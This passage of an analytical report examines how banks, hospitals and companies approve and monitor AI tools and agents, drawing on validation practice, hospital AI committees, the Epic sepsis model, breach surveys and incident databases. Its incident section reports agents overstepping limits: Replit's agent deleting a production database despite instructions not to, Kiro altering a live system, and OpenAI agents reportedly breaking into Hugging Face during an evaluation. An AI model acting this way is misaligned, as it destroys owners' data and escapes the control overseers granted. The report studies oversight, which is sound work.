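The review group was formally independent but seems to have lacked the standing to make a powerful office wait. Better validation might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers who ignored those warnings might also have ignored an accurate VaR. Although one infamous case can't establish how often validation fails, it shows why a firm should check whether teams have met the conditions of an approval, particularly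 when a conditional approval lets them start early.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most obvious difficulty is the number of agents. At the bank with 1,200 agents in the earlier example, changes of language model alone would require about 1,030 reviews a year. If each review takes one person eight weeks, and a validator works 44 weeks a year, the bank needs about 187 validators. If it gives the full review to the riskiest 5% and spends one day on each of the others, it needs about 14. The eight weeks is an assumption, but validating every agent as thoroughly as a major credit model would not be sensible at any plausible figure. The lower figure also depends on sorting the agents correctly by risk, since one day might not be enough to discover that a supposedly harmless agent can edit payment details.

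Validators would also have to change what they test. They can compare a credit model's predicted probabilities with actual defaults, but an accounts-payable agent produces a series of actions, which may differ each time even when the result is the same. Validators can count harmful errors in trials, but they need many trials to rule out rare ones. If an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Showing at that confidence level that fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes wrong therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. An agent that just met that standard and processed 10,000 invoices a month could still make about ten bad payments a month. The trials are also of little use in predicting how the agent would handle invoices that criminals design to deceive it.

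After a supplier changes the language model, the bank can't assume that its earlier validation results still hold. Morrison Foerster reports that under the OCC's framework, the scope, frequency and independence of checks may depend on how fast a system changes, how much its output varies and how far the bank relies on outside models that suppliers keep updating. Banks therefore have to rely more on monitoring after launch for an agent than for a credit model that stays the same for two years.

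Suppliers' secrecy is a familiar problem for banks. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a supplier may not hand over its code, data or methods, but says the bank should still understand the product's design, data and performance. This is harder with a large language model than with a purchased credit score, because the bank may know little about the training data and even the developer can't fully explain a particular answer. Validators therefore have to rely more on checking outcomes and limiting what the agent can do. Nutter suggests that banks require suppliers to notify them when adding AI features to existing products, because those features might otherwise go unreviewed by the bank.

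Another difference is that agents work together. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, points out that SR 11-7 assumed individual models, each with a named owner and an independent validator, while agents operate in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each handles 98% of cases correctly, their errors are independent, and none corrects another's mistakes. The chain then handles about 90% of cases correctly. Five validators could each approve an agent with a 2% error rate without anyone having approved the chain's error rate of about 10%. Someone needs to test the complete process, and a single business unit can do that only if it controls every agent in the chain.

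This is a stronger argument for a central inventory than for central approval. A central department can see that 40 agents depend on the same language model, which no single team would know, and can warn all their owners when that model develops a fault. It doesn't need to have approved the agents to do this.

Bank validators approve a model for a stated purpose, and a new purpose calls for new analysis. This is also a useful way to define an agent's approval. Nutter reports that the OCC's framework applies the same idea to agents, treating activity outside the approved purpose as a possible control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the accounts-payable agent corrects an outdated address in the supplier file, the correction may be accurate, but it shows that the agent can change records nobody meant it to change.

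Most published material on agents in banks is advice, and there is little data on what banks are doing. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) describes a lawyer's recommendation that banks document what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down, especially if agents can change account records or carry out transactions. Cao's *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (2026) similarly urges banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Banks may not yet do all this routinely, since they are still being advised to.

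State regulators are also preparing to ask banks about their use of AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these regulators supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. If regulators collect the answers in a consistent form and publish the totals, the examinations could eventually provide the missing figures on how many agents banks run, how long banks take to approve them and how often validators demand changes.

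FinCo is still one of the few financial companies whose approval of agents has been described in detail. A team there waited six months for approval of a low-risk prototype. A validator could reasonably spend that long on a model that sets the capital for a whole bank, but FinCo could have limited what the prototype was able to do and let the team start while the review continued, as SR 26-2 allows for ordinary models.

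## AI committees in hospitals

Many American hospitals have a committee that reviews AI tools before clinicians use them on patients. Most members have other jobs and judge evidence that others have gathered, so these committees are more like an ordinary company's review board than a bank's team of full-time validators.

Most of the tools in the published accounts are predictive models rather than agents. A typical one estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. The evidence therefore applies best to agents that propose actions to a person, such as an accounts-payable agent that can't release payments itself.

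### How Duke Health reviews a tool

Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, moved from distributed to central approval in January 2021 through a program called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight (ABCDS). Nicoleta Economou, who directs the program, told Chiscop-Head that Duke had previously relied on project teams to check their own work and hadn't known how many tools it had.

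A team starts by registering its tool and naming the person responsible for it. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* applies this to any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, whether it is a model that learned from data, a set of rules that clinicians agreed on, or a tool that follows the accepted standard of care. These classes are a rough guide to risk, because medical literature already supports a standard-of-care tool, while a new machine-learning model may have been tested only by its developers. But the classes don't reflect how much harm an error could cause, which could be far greater for a well-established chemotherapy dosing formula than for a novel model that predicts missed appointments.

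A tool then passes through four phases, which Duke Health describes as development or selection, testing, demonstration and deployment. The committee reviews it between phases and at intervals after deployment. Doctors, nurses, data scientists and a lawyer take part, and three subcommittees do more specialized work.

Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for a fast-track review, lists the evidence a team may have to supply. The team summarizes the tool's risks and benefits, including the effects of false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations. It checks the tool against the charts of a small but representative group of patients, and provides training materials and a fact sheet for users. It also proposes how often to monitor the tool, with which measures, and what would justify updating or retiring it. Writing down the reasons for retirement before launch is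 a good idea, because a team that already depends on a tool will be less willing to name them.

During testing, the tool runs on live data from Duke's patients, but clinicians don't see its output. Hasan and Sendak (2024), in *Organizational Governance of AI*, illustrate why this matters with a model built at Duke to predict sepsis in children. The developers trained it on data from 17,491 hospital visits and tested it on 6,545 later ones. The model scored 0.86 for discrimination, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a setting that caught half the cases, about 61% of its alarms were correct.

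The developers expected about two alarms a day, but in a two-month silent trial the model produced 30 a day, or roughly 1,800 for 1,475 visits. It flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. The developers attributed the problem to label leakage, in which a model learns from information that gives away the answer and won't be available in real use. They retrained it without a processing step called layer normalization. Its discrimination on old records fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78, but a measure that depends more on how many alarms are correct fell from 0.48 to 0.01, showing that most of the model's apparent ability to pick out the rare sick child had not been real.

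Two tests on old records had not revealed this fault, and a committee that read only the discrimination scores would have missed it too. The developers found it themselves, so a central committee may contribute most in such a case by making sure that no team skips the silent trial. The accounts-payable agent could go through a similar trial, proposing payments for two months while clerks paid invoices as before. That would reveal many of its errors, but not whether the clerks would later approve its proposals without reading them.

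After a model launches, Duke's innovation institute checks its input data continuously and compares its performance with its original results every month, quarter or year. The institute measures outcomes twice a year for most tools. Its plan for Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis tool for adults, also includes monthly governance committee meetings and user training twice a year.

### What Duke has published about its decisions

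*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program was managing 52 models. The program was about 17 months old, so it had added roughly three models a month, though some were probably already in use. The company with 1,200 agents in the earlier example would have to review 86 changed agents each month.

Economou later said the program knew of about 60 tools. Only about 40 were registered, although Duke had made registration compulsory or was about to. When asked for a case in which the committee had prevented harm, she described a team that talked to the reviewers and then tested its model without a demographic variable. The team removed the variable, which eliminated a bias involving one group of patients, before anyone used the model in the clinic.

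Duke's main accounts of the program omit how many tools the committee has refused and how long its decisions take. Most come from people who run the program or work with it.

### Other ways to divide the decision

Reviewers at Stanford Health Care use FURM assessments to judge whether a model is fair, useful and reliable. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes the process, which includes an ethical review, simulations of the tool's usefulness, financial projections, a check of technical feasibility and a plan for monitoring. The reviewers had assessed six tools, two of which had moved into planning and implementation. The other four had not necessarily been rejected, and six tools are too few to calculate a meaningful approval rate.

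Stanford's simulations account for limits on staff time, which a test of accuracy can miss. Suppose a model correctly identifies 50 patients a day who would benefit from a nurse's visit, but the nurses have time for only 10. The hospital would get at most a fifth of the benefit of visiting all 50, unless the model could also pick out the patients who would benefit most. A company could have the same problem with an agent that flags 400 suspicious invoices a day for two clerks.

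Stanford also tests models silently. It used *DEPLOYR*, a system for running custom models inside its medical records, to try out 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models performed differently on live data than old records had suggested, which supports Duke's experience with a larger set of models.

Hospital systems also differ over who has the final say. Parker, Economou and Silcox, in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, worked with six systems that had established AI governance and interviewed people at others. In some systems, the review team or a larger governance group decides. In others, the reviewers advise senior executives or whoever is paying for the tool. If executives want a tool that the reviewers advise against, the reviewers may have to help make it safer. An advisory committee can improve a tool, but it has real authority only if decision-makers usually follow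 its advice.

Smaller hospital systems tended to centralize their reviews, while very large ones varied. Some had a central team assess each tool in detail and let the regions decide whether to use it. Others kept legal and privacy review central but left clinical performance to local reviewers. Others centrally reviewed software meant for the whole enterprise and let departments review their own tools.

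Several of these arrangements divide a decision by subject instead of by risk, much as the firms in Weill's survey gave technical and business questions to different people. Each reviewer may then assume that another has considered a problem that falls between their subjects, such as whether an accounts-payable agent would pay a forged invoice that matched a real order.

Many hospitals have less formal arrangements. Nong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centers for *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools in the Context of Uncertainty and Evolving Regulation*. They found three types of governance, which *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. Interpersonal governance depends on particular people rather than an established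 process, so it can be quick but may disappear when they leave. The interviews can't show how common each type is, because 13 teaching hospitals are a small and unusually well-resourced sample.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital technology. In the *Health Affairs* article *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,425 hospitals' responses to the 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. This means about 40% of all the hospitals had tested any models for accuracy locally, and about 29% had tested any for bias.

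In the federal health technology office's analysis of the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% evaluated it after launch. These figures are much higher than those in the other analysis, but the two analyses may not have counted partial checks the same way, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress. A hospital that tests one of its ten models could also give the same answer as one that tests all ten.

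Health systems are more likely to have an AI committee than a good record of the AI it is supposed to oversee. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health technology executives, and Censinet, which sells risk management software. In that survey, 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI running in their clinics. Some systems without an automated inventory may keep a list by hand, which could be enough for 20 tools but would be hard to keep accurate for several hundred.

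### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic medical records to many large American hospitals, included a sepsis model in its software. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before University of Michigan researchers published the best-known independent test of it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They checked how well the model's scores predicted which patients developed sepsis, counting only scores from before the sepsis began.

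Wong and colleagues measured the model's discrimination at 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents. The table shows what would have happened if the hospital had sent an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

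The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. In most of the cases it caught, doctors gave antibiotics promptly anyway. The model caught only 183 patients who didn't get timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold suited a team willing to accept more false alarms to catch more cases. Tuning the threshold can't improve how well the model distinguishes cases from non-cases, so a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases.

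Nobody seems to have a complete record of what the hospitals checked before they turned the model on. Wong and colleagues noted that little independent evidence on the model was available, even though many hospitals were using it. Michael Pencina, who co-chairs Duke's committee, said in the Research Triangle Regional Partnership's *Duke AI Health* that many hospitals had built or bought AI systems and run them "sometimes with little oversight".

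In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Later studies found further problems with the original version, but they did not test the redesigned one. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the original's performance varied among nine hospitals in a single network. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, found that its discrimination fell from 0.62 to about the level of guessing when they counted only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. The model apparently got much of its information from the doctors' own orders.

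A central committee that relied on Epic's documents would probably have approved the model, since a score of about 0.8 looks respectable. Local testing would have revealed the problem, and a large hospital could have done it quickly. Michigan had about 120 hospitalizations a day, of which about eight involved sepsis. A month of silent testing would have covered about 240 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 33% to within about six percentage points. A hospital a tenth the size would have a margin of error of about 19 points after one month, and would need ten months to reach the same precision.

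Small hospitals could pool their results, but given the variation that Lyons and colleagues found, a good average could hide a hospital where the model fails. Small hospitals may also have no one who can run the test. In the 2023 survey, hospitals with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a larger system were more likely to test models locally. The sepsis case therefore supports local testing that a central body requires and helps to carry out. A department may not test a tool if it can buy the tool without doing so, and a committee can't replace the test with a closer review of the supplier's brochure.

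To catch some errors, a reviewer also has to question what a model is supposed to predict. Hussein and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. It could still have scored very well on a local test of how accurately it predicted costs. An independent reviewer with clinical knowledge is more likely to notice that cost is the wrong target.

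### Whether patients do better

The evidence so far covers process and accuracy. Nobody appears to have compared patients' outcomes at similar hospitals with and without an AI committee, so there is no direct evidence that committees save lives or prevent injuries. Such a comparison would have to separate the committee's effect from the other advantages of hospitals that can afford one.

A few studies have measured what individual tools do for patients, and one found evidence in favor of Epic's model. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of the model with 598 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for only one of the two groups. The typical patient in the alert group got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, patients in the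 alert group also spent 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

The trial took place in a single hospital, and alerting the pharmacists may have helped as much as the model did. Still, it gives committees a reason not to judge a tool only by its discrimination. A model that is mediocre across a whole hospital can be useful in one department if the staff respond well to it. Refusing it everywhere because of Michigan's results could therefore have been a false refusal. A committee could instead approve a tool for one department on the condition that the hospital measures the results there.

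### Watching a tool after launch

By 2026, health technology leaders were complaining that their committees governed a tool's launch much better than the years that followed. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports this as the main theme of a July meeting of about 50 executives, academics and sponsors in Los Angeles. This complaint and the federal figure of 79% for evaluation after launch could both be true. Parker and colleagues found that hospitals often concentrated their monitoring in the pilot phase or just after launch, and some hospitals might have counted a single check in the first month as evaluation.

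A hospital AI committee's monitoring work grows as the tools it has approved accumulate. If a committee approves three tools a month, as Duke's did at first, and retires none, it will have 180 after five years. Checking each one twice a year would then mean 360 checks a year, ten times the number of new approvals. A committee with enough staff for its first year could therefore be far behind by its fifth, even if proposals kept arriving at the same rate.

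Hospitals may also leave this work out of their budgets. One leader at the meeting said that radiology tools for flagging urgent scans had each required training, governance and compliance work that never appeared in the business case for buying them. If approval depended on a realistic estimate of those costs, some tools would no longer seem worthwhile. Others might replace an older tool instead of being added alongside it.

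The hospital also has to learn when a tool contributes to an injury. Hospitals normally rely on clinicians, patients and families to report safety problems, but *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that patients seldom know AI was involved, and that clinicians may not know either or may blame something else. A report might describe a late diagnosis without mentioning that a model had ranked the patient as low risk. Some health systems now have AI specialists review any safety report that might involve an AI tool. Joyce and colleagues also recommend keeping the people who oversee a tool separate from those who deploy it, and deciding in advance who reviews the monitoring results and who can pause the tool.

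National guidance has moved in the same direction. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and the coalition is an industry and academic group that Duke helped to found. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, bias, training, monitoring after launch and confidential reporting of safety problems. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance treats declining performance and near misses as safety events, so a hospital needn't wait for an injury before investigating. Because the guidance is voluntary, hospitals that already monitor their tools may be the most likely to follow it.

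Hospitals also have to decide who may approve updates to an AI system. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, by Tian, Zhao and colleagues, describes an AI platform at a large hospital in Hebei, China. During the platform's first 18 months, the hospital suspended one use of it until it had settled who had authority over updates. Settling this before launch would have been better, but suspending that use was safer than letting the developers assume that the original approval covered every later version.

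### AI that arrives inside other software

Committees can review only the tools they know about, and hospitals get much of their AI from companies whose software they already use. In the 2023 survey, 79% of the hospitals that used predictive models had models from the supplier of their electronic medical records. When a supplier adds a feature to a product under an existing contract, no department has to propose it, so nobody fills in the committee's form.

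Parker and colleagues report that some hospitals ask their IT and procurement offices to identify tools that should go to the committee. They acknowledge that some tools still go unnoticed, and that it is hard to spot when a supplier adds AI to existing software or significantly updates a tool. Duke now has a single intake process for all technology decisions, with additional oversight for AI, according to healthsystemCIO's *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). That should help with new purchases, but it may miss AI features that suppliers turn on in software the hospital already uses.

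Administrative software can fall outside an AI committee's authority even when the committee knows about it. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* explains that the AI committee at UW Health in Wisconsin doesn't oversee models with no clear connection to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. The committee therefore wouldn't oversee an accounts-payable agent inside the hospital's finance software, however much money the agent could move. This gap is becoming more important, since billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI between 2023 and 2024 in the federal analysis.

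UW Health's committee also doesn't necessarily review AI inside a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has approved, if the hospital can't modify it and its performance is well established. Duke's fast-track form still calls for test results from Duke's own systems even when the agency has cleared an algorithm. UW Health's approach saves work on devices that behave much the same everywhere, while Duke's is more likely to catch a tool that works well in general but receives the wrong data from the local record system.

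Jennifer McCaney, the chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the Los Angeles meeting that no health system could monitor every AI model inside its suppliers' products. She expects hospitals to choose suppliers partly for how well they monitor their own models. Suppliers are well placed to notice a fault that affects hundreds of customers, but relying on them alone is dangerous, as Epic's figures for the sepsis model were much better than Michigan's. A hospital could require suppliers to announce new AI features, as Nutter suggests for banks, and to keep them switched off until someone has reviewed them. Large hospital systems would get such terms more easily than small ones.

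Clinicians also bring in AI themselves. In a 2026 survey by the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, nearly a fifth of health workers and administrators said they had used an AI tool without authorization. Wolters Kluwer sells approved alternatives, so it benefits from concern about unapproved ones. At the Los Angeles meeting, a moderator asked who would be tempted to use their favorite AI at work instead of the approved one if they could get away with it. Almost everyone raised a hand, in a room that included many executives.

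Nasim Eftekhari, the chief AI and analytics officer at City of Hope, a cancer center, said her doctors loved OpenEvidence, a free AI tool for medical questions. She thought telling them to stop would work only if the approved tool was at least as good. City of Hope wants its own platform to attract 80% to 90% of the one-off AI use that now happens outside governance.

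## What incident records show about approved and unapproved tools

Records of past incidents don't yet show whether approved AI tools do less harm than unapproved ones. The largest study covers only organizations that had already suffered a data breach, and the main public databases of AI incidents don't record whether anyone had approved the tool. Individual cases offer more detail, and in most of the famous ones someone had approved the tool.

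### IBM's data breach studies

The most widely quoted figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organizations, 20% said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI (unapproved AI tools), 69% said they hadn't and 11% were unsure. A breach involving AI that the organization had authorized was reported by 13%. IBM also reports that high levels of shadow AI added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach.

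Every organization in the study had a breach, so the 20% doesn't measure how likely shadow AI is to lead to one. Estimating that would also require data on organizations that used shadow AI and had no breach. Shadow AI also may not have caused all of these breaches. IBM's summary attributes them to shadow AI incidents, but the question printed with the results was only whether the organization had experienced such an incident. A company could have answered yes if it lost data to a phishing email and separately caught an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot.

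Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organizations with a lot of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000. These averages include all of the organizations' breaches, whether or not they involved shadow AI. Breaches also cost $740,000 more at organizations with complex security systems than at those with simpler ones. Many organizations could be in both higher-cost groups, and IBM's figures don't separate the two effects.

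Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches. The overall average includes the shadow AI cases, so if each organization counts equally, those cases cost about $240,000 more than the rest. Breaches involving authorized AI cost an average of $4.46 million. Shadow AI incidents disrupted operations in 39% of cases, compared with 31% for authorized AI. These are the study's most direct comparisons of unapproved and approved AI, but they include only about 120 organizations with shadow AI incidents and 78 with authorized AI incidents, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

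Ponemon acknowledges that its sampling wasn't scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It thinks the sample favors organizations with mature security programs. It estimated costs from interviews rather than accounting records, and it excluded breaches of fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the work.

IBM's 2026 report covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the share of organizations with incidents involving shadow AI, or unapproved AI, rose from 20% to 43%, while the share with breaches of their own AI systems rose from 13% to 21%. The average shadow AI breach cost $5.39 million and the average breach of any kind $4.99 million, so shadow AI breaches now cost roughly $700,000 more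 on average than other breaches. Employees were probably using more unapproved AI, but organizations may also have become better at finding it, and the report uses a different sample each year.

IBM has less data on approval. In 2025, 37% of the organizations had a policy for governing AI, and 45% of those, or about 17% of the whole sample, had a strict approval process. The report doesn't compare shadow AI incidents at organizations with and without such a process, which would be the most useful comparison for anyone choosing an approval system. AI governance policies were associated with breaches that cost about $147,000 less, but a policy might lower the cost of breaches without reducing their number. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the 45% figure for strict approval fell to 38% in the 2026 edition.

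One often-repeated finding is that nearly all organizations with a breach of their AI systems lacked proper access controls (97% in 2025 and 92% in 2026). But ComplexDiscovery reports that only 40% of all organizations in the 2026 study applied access controls to AI. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organizations without an AI breach also lacked these controls. That is still far below 92%, but people who have just had a breach are more likely to describe their controls as inadequate.

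IBM (2026) attributes 27% of these breaches to compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and another 27% to badly configured cloud systems. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), open-source and vendor-supplied AI had similar incident rates. An approval board that spends most of its meeting choosing between models, rather than examining connections, plug-ins and cloud configuration, would probably miss many of the problems that lead to breaches.

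### What the public databases record

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has proposed a standard form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the form's 29 questions, seven of which are mandatory. Their topics include the kind of harm, its severity, the business function involved and the system's autonomy. No question covers whether the organization using the system had approved it. The closest one is about unintended or wrongful use, but an employee can use an unapproved chatbot as its maker intended.

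The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm and near harm, offers several schemes that classify incidents mostly by harm, technical cause and sector. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. They also point out that investigators need an organization's records of who approved a system and how staff could escalate a problem. News articles, the usual source for public databases, rarely include either.

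The most detailed collection of agent incidents is the Agent Incident Registry, which has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026 (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*). The records cover how an agent acted, how autonomous it was and whether anyone was harmed, but the published fields don't include whether the organization had approved the agent. Kumar and colleagues also left permissions out of their analysis because too few sources described them.

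In the registry, "approval-gated" means that the agent asks a person before it acts, not that an organization has approved it. Harm occurred in 8% of the records for these agents, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that asking a person prevents most of the harm. Most of the records for approval-gated agents came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a flaw, usually without hurting anybody. Only two came from real attacks or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents.

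A few prolific sources also have a large effect on the share of records that involve real harm. That share is 24% across the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, but it rises to 31% without the records from a single security website and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources. These percentages don't measure the share of agents that cause harm.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six stages between an incident and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant. If an incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 26% of incidents reach the database. Lowering that chance to 70% reduces the share to about 12%.

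AI incident databases contain little about mistakes inside an ordinary manufacturer. If an accounts-payable agent pays an invoice twice and the supplier returns the money, the finance department has no reason to call a journalist, so the error never enters a database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, acknowledges that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the paper's sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

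### Seven well-known incidents

In the table of individual cases, "approved" means that somebody with authority had let people use the tool, even if no committee reviewed it. The last column gives a judgment about whether a competent review before use, covering the tool, its data and its permissions, would have revealed the problem.

| Incident | Who had approved the tool | What it could reach | What went wrong | Would a review have caught it? |
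|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | The semiconductor division | Whatever employees typed in | Employees entered confidential source code | Possibly |
| New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, 2025 | Nobody | A spreadsheet about applicants to a housing program | A contractor uploaded it to an outside AI tool | Probably, if the contractor had asked |
| Replit, July 2025 | The user, who ran the company | A live database | The agent deleted the data | Probably |
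| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Each customer company | Customer records in Salesforce | Intruders used the supplier's access to copy records | Unlikely, but it could have limited the loss |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Each customer company | Users' email and documents | Researchers found a flaw that could leak data | Unlikely |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon | A live computing environment | A service was down for 13 hours | Probably |
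| Binance, October 2026 | Apparently Binance | Unclear | Thieves hijacked the tool during a larger theft | Impossible to tell |

Samsung is a standard example of shadow AI. Canale and Soulis recount that it banned generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But Economist Korea, the business magazine that broke the story in March 2023, reported that Samsung's semiconductor division had allowed staff to use ChatGPT less than three weeks earlier, with a warning about confidential information. The division had approved the tool but not this use of it, so a database with a single yes-or-no field for approval could classify the case either way.

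The Australian case is the only one in the table where the organization clearly hadn't authorized the tool. The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority announced in October 2025 that in March a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to an unauthorized AI tool. The spreadsheet held personal information about up to 3,000 people who had applied to a program for flood-affected homes. Almost any reviewer would have refused this upload, but an approval process can't prevent uploads that people make without requesting approval.

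In the Replit and Kiro cases, the tool had permission to change a live system. Kumar and colleagues report that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application and described the episode publicly. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. A reviewer who asked what the agent could delete would probably have spotted the danger, but Lemkin wanted the tool and could approve it himself, so nobody else was likely to ask.

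Amazon disputes the Financial Times's account of an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The newspaper reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December, after engineers let Kiro make changes and it deleted and recreated part of a system. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access controls, not AI, and said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region. It then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. On either account, checking what Kiro could change would have been more useful than checking whether it was a good coding tool.

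A customer's approval board would have had much less chance of preventing the Drift or EchoLeak incidents. Drift is a sales chatbot that companies connect to their customer records. Intruders who broke into the systems of its supplier, Salesloft, gained access to the records of many companies that used it. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations may have been affected. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accepted responsibility for choosing the tool and found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data. A reviewer couldn't have predicted the break-in at Salesloft but could have asked whether a chatbot needed to read so many records. An incident database might reasonably exclude this case because the AI didn't malfunction.

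EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many companies had bought and switched on. Security researchers found it and Microsoft fixed it. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to customers. Finding the flaw took specialists, so a committee that met once a month to read Microsoft's documents would almost certainly have missed it.

*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, from The Record (November 2026), puts the loss from the cryptocurrency exchange at about $6.3 billion. The thieves hijacked Binance's own AI tool during the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the whole loss on a failure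 of AI approval. In another case that began with authorized use, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a sanctioned evaluation in July, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR.

Six of the seven cases in the table involved a tool with some form of approval, but the public accounts contain little information about whether anyone reviewed the tools carefully, so the cases don't show that approval fails. A department head can approve a chatbot by announcing that staff may use it, without necessarily examining it. The table also lists famous incidents, and reporters are more likely to hear about an outage at Amazon than about a clerk secretly using a chatbot. Hindsight also affects the last column, because it's easy to say that a reviewer would have asked the right question once that question is known.

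### Why more incidents can mean a lower rate

Suppose a firm has 1,000 approved AI tools and 200 unapproved ones. The table shows what happens in a year, including incidents the firm never discovers.

| | Approved | Unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in use | 1,000 | 200 |
| Incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents per 100 tools | 2 | 5 |
| Incidents the firm discovers | 18 | 4 |
| Average loss per incident | $200,000 | $30,000 |
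| Loss per tool | $4,000 | $1,500 |

Approved tools cause two thirds of the incidents, but an unapproved tool is two and a half times as likely to cause one. Approved tools account for an even larger share of the incidents the firm discovers, 18 of 22, so they look worse in its records.

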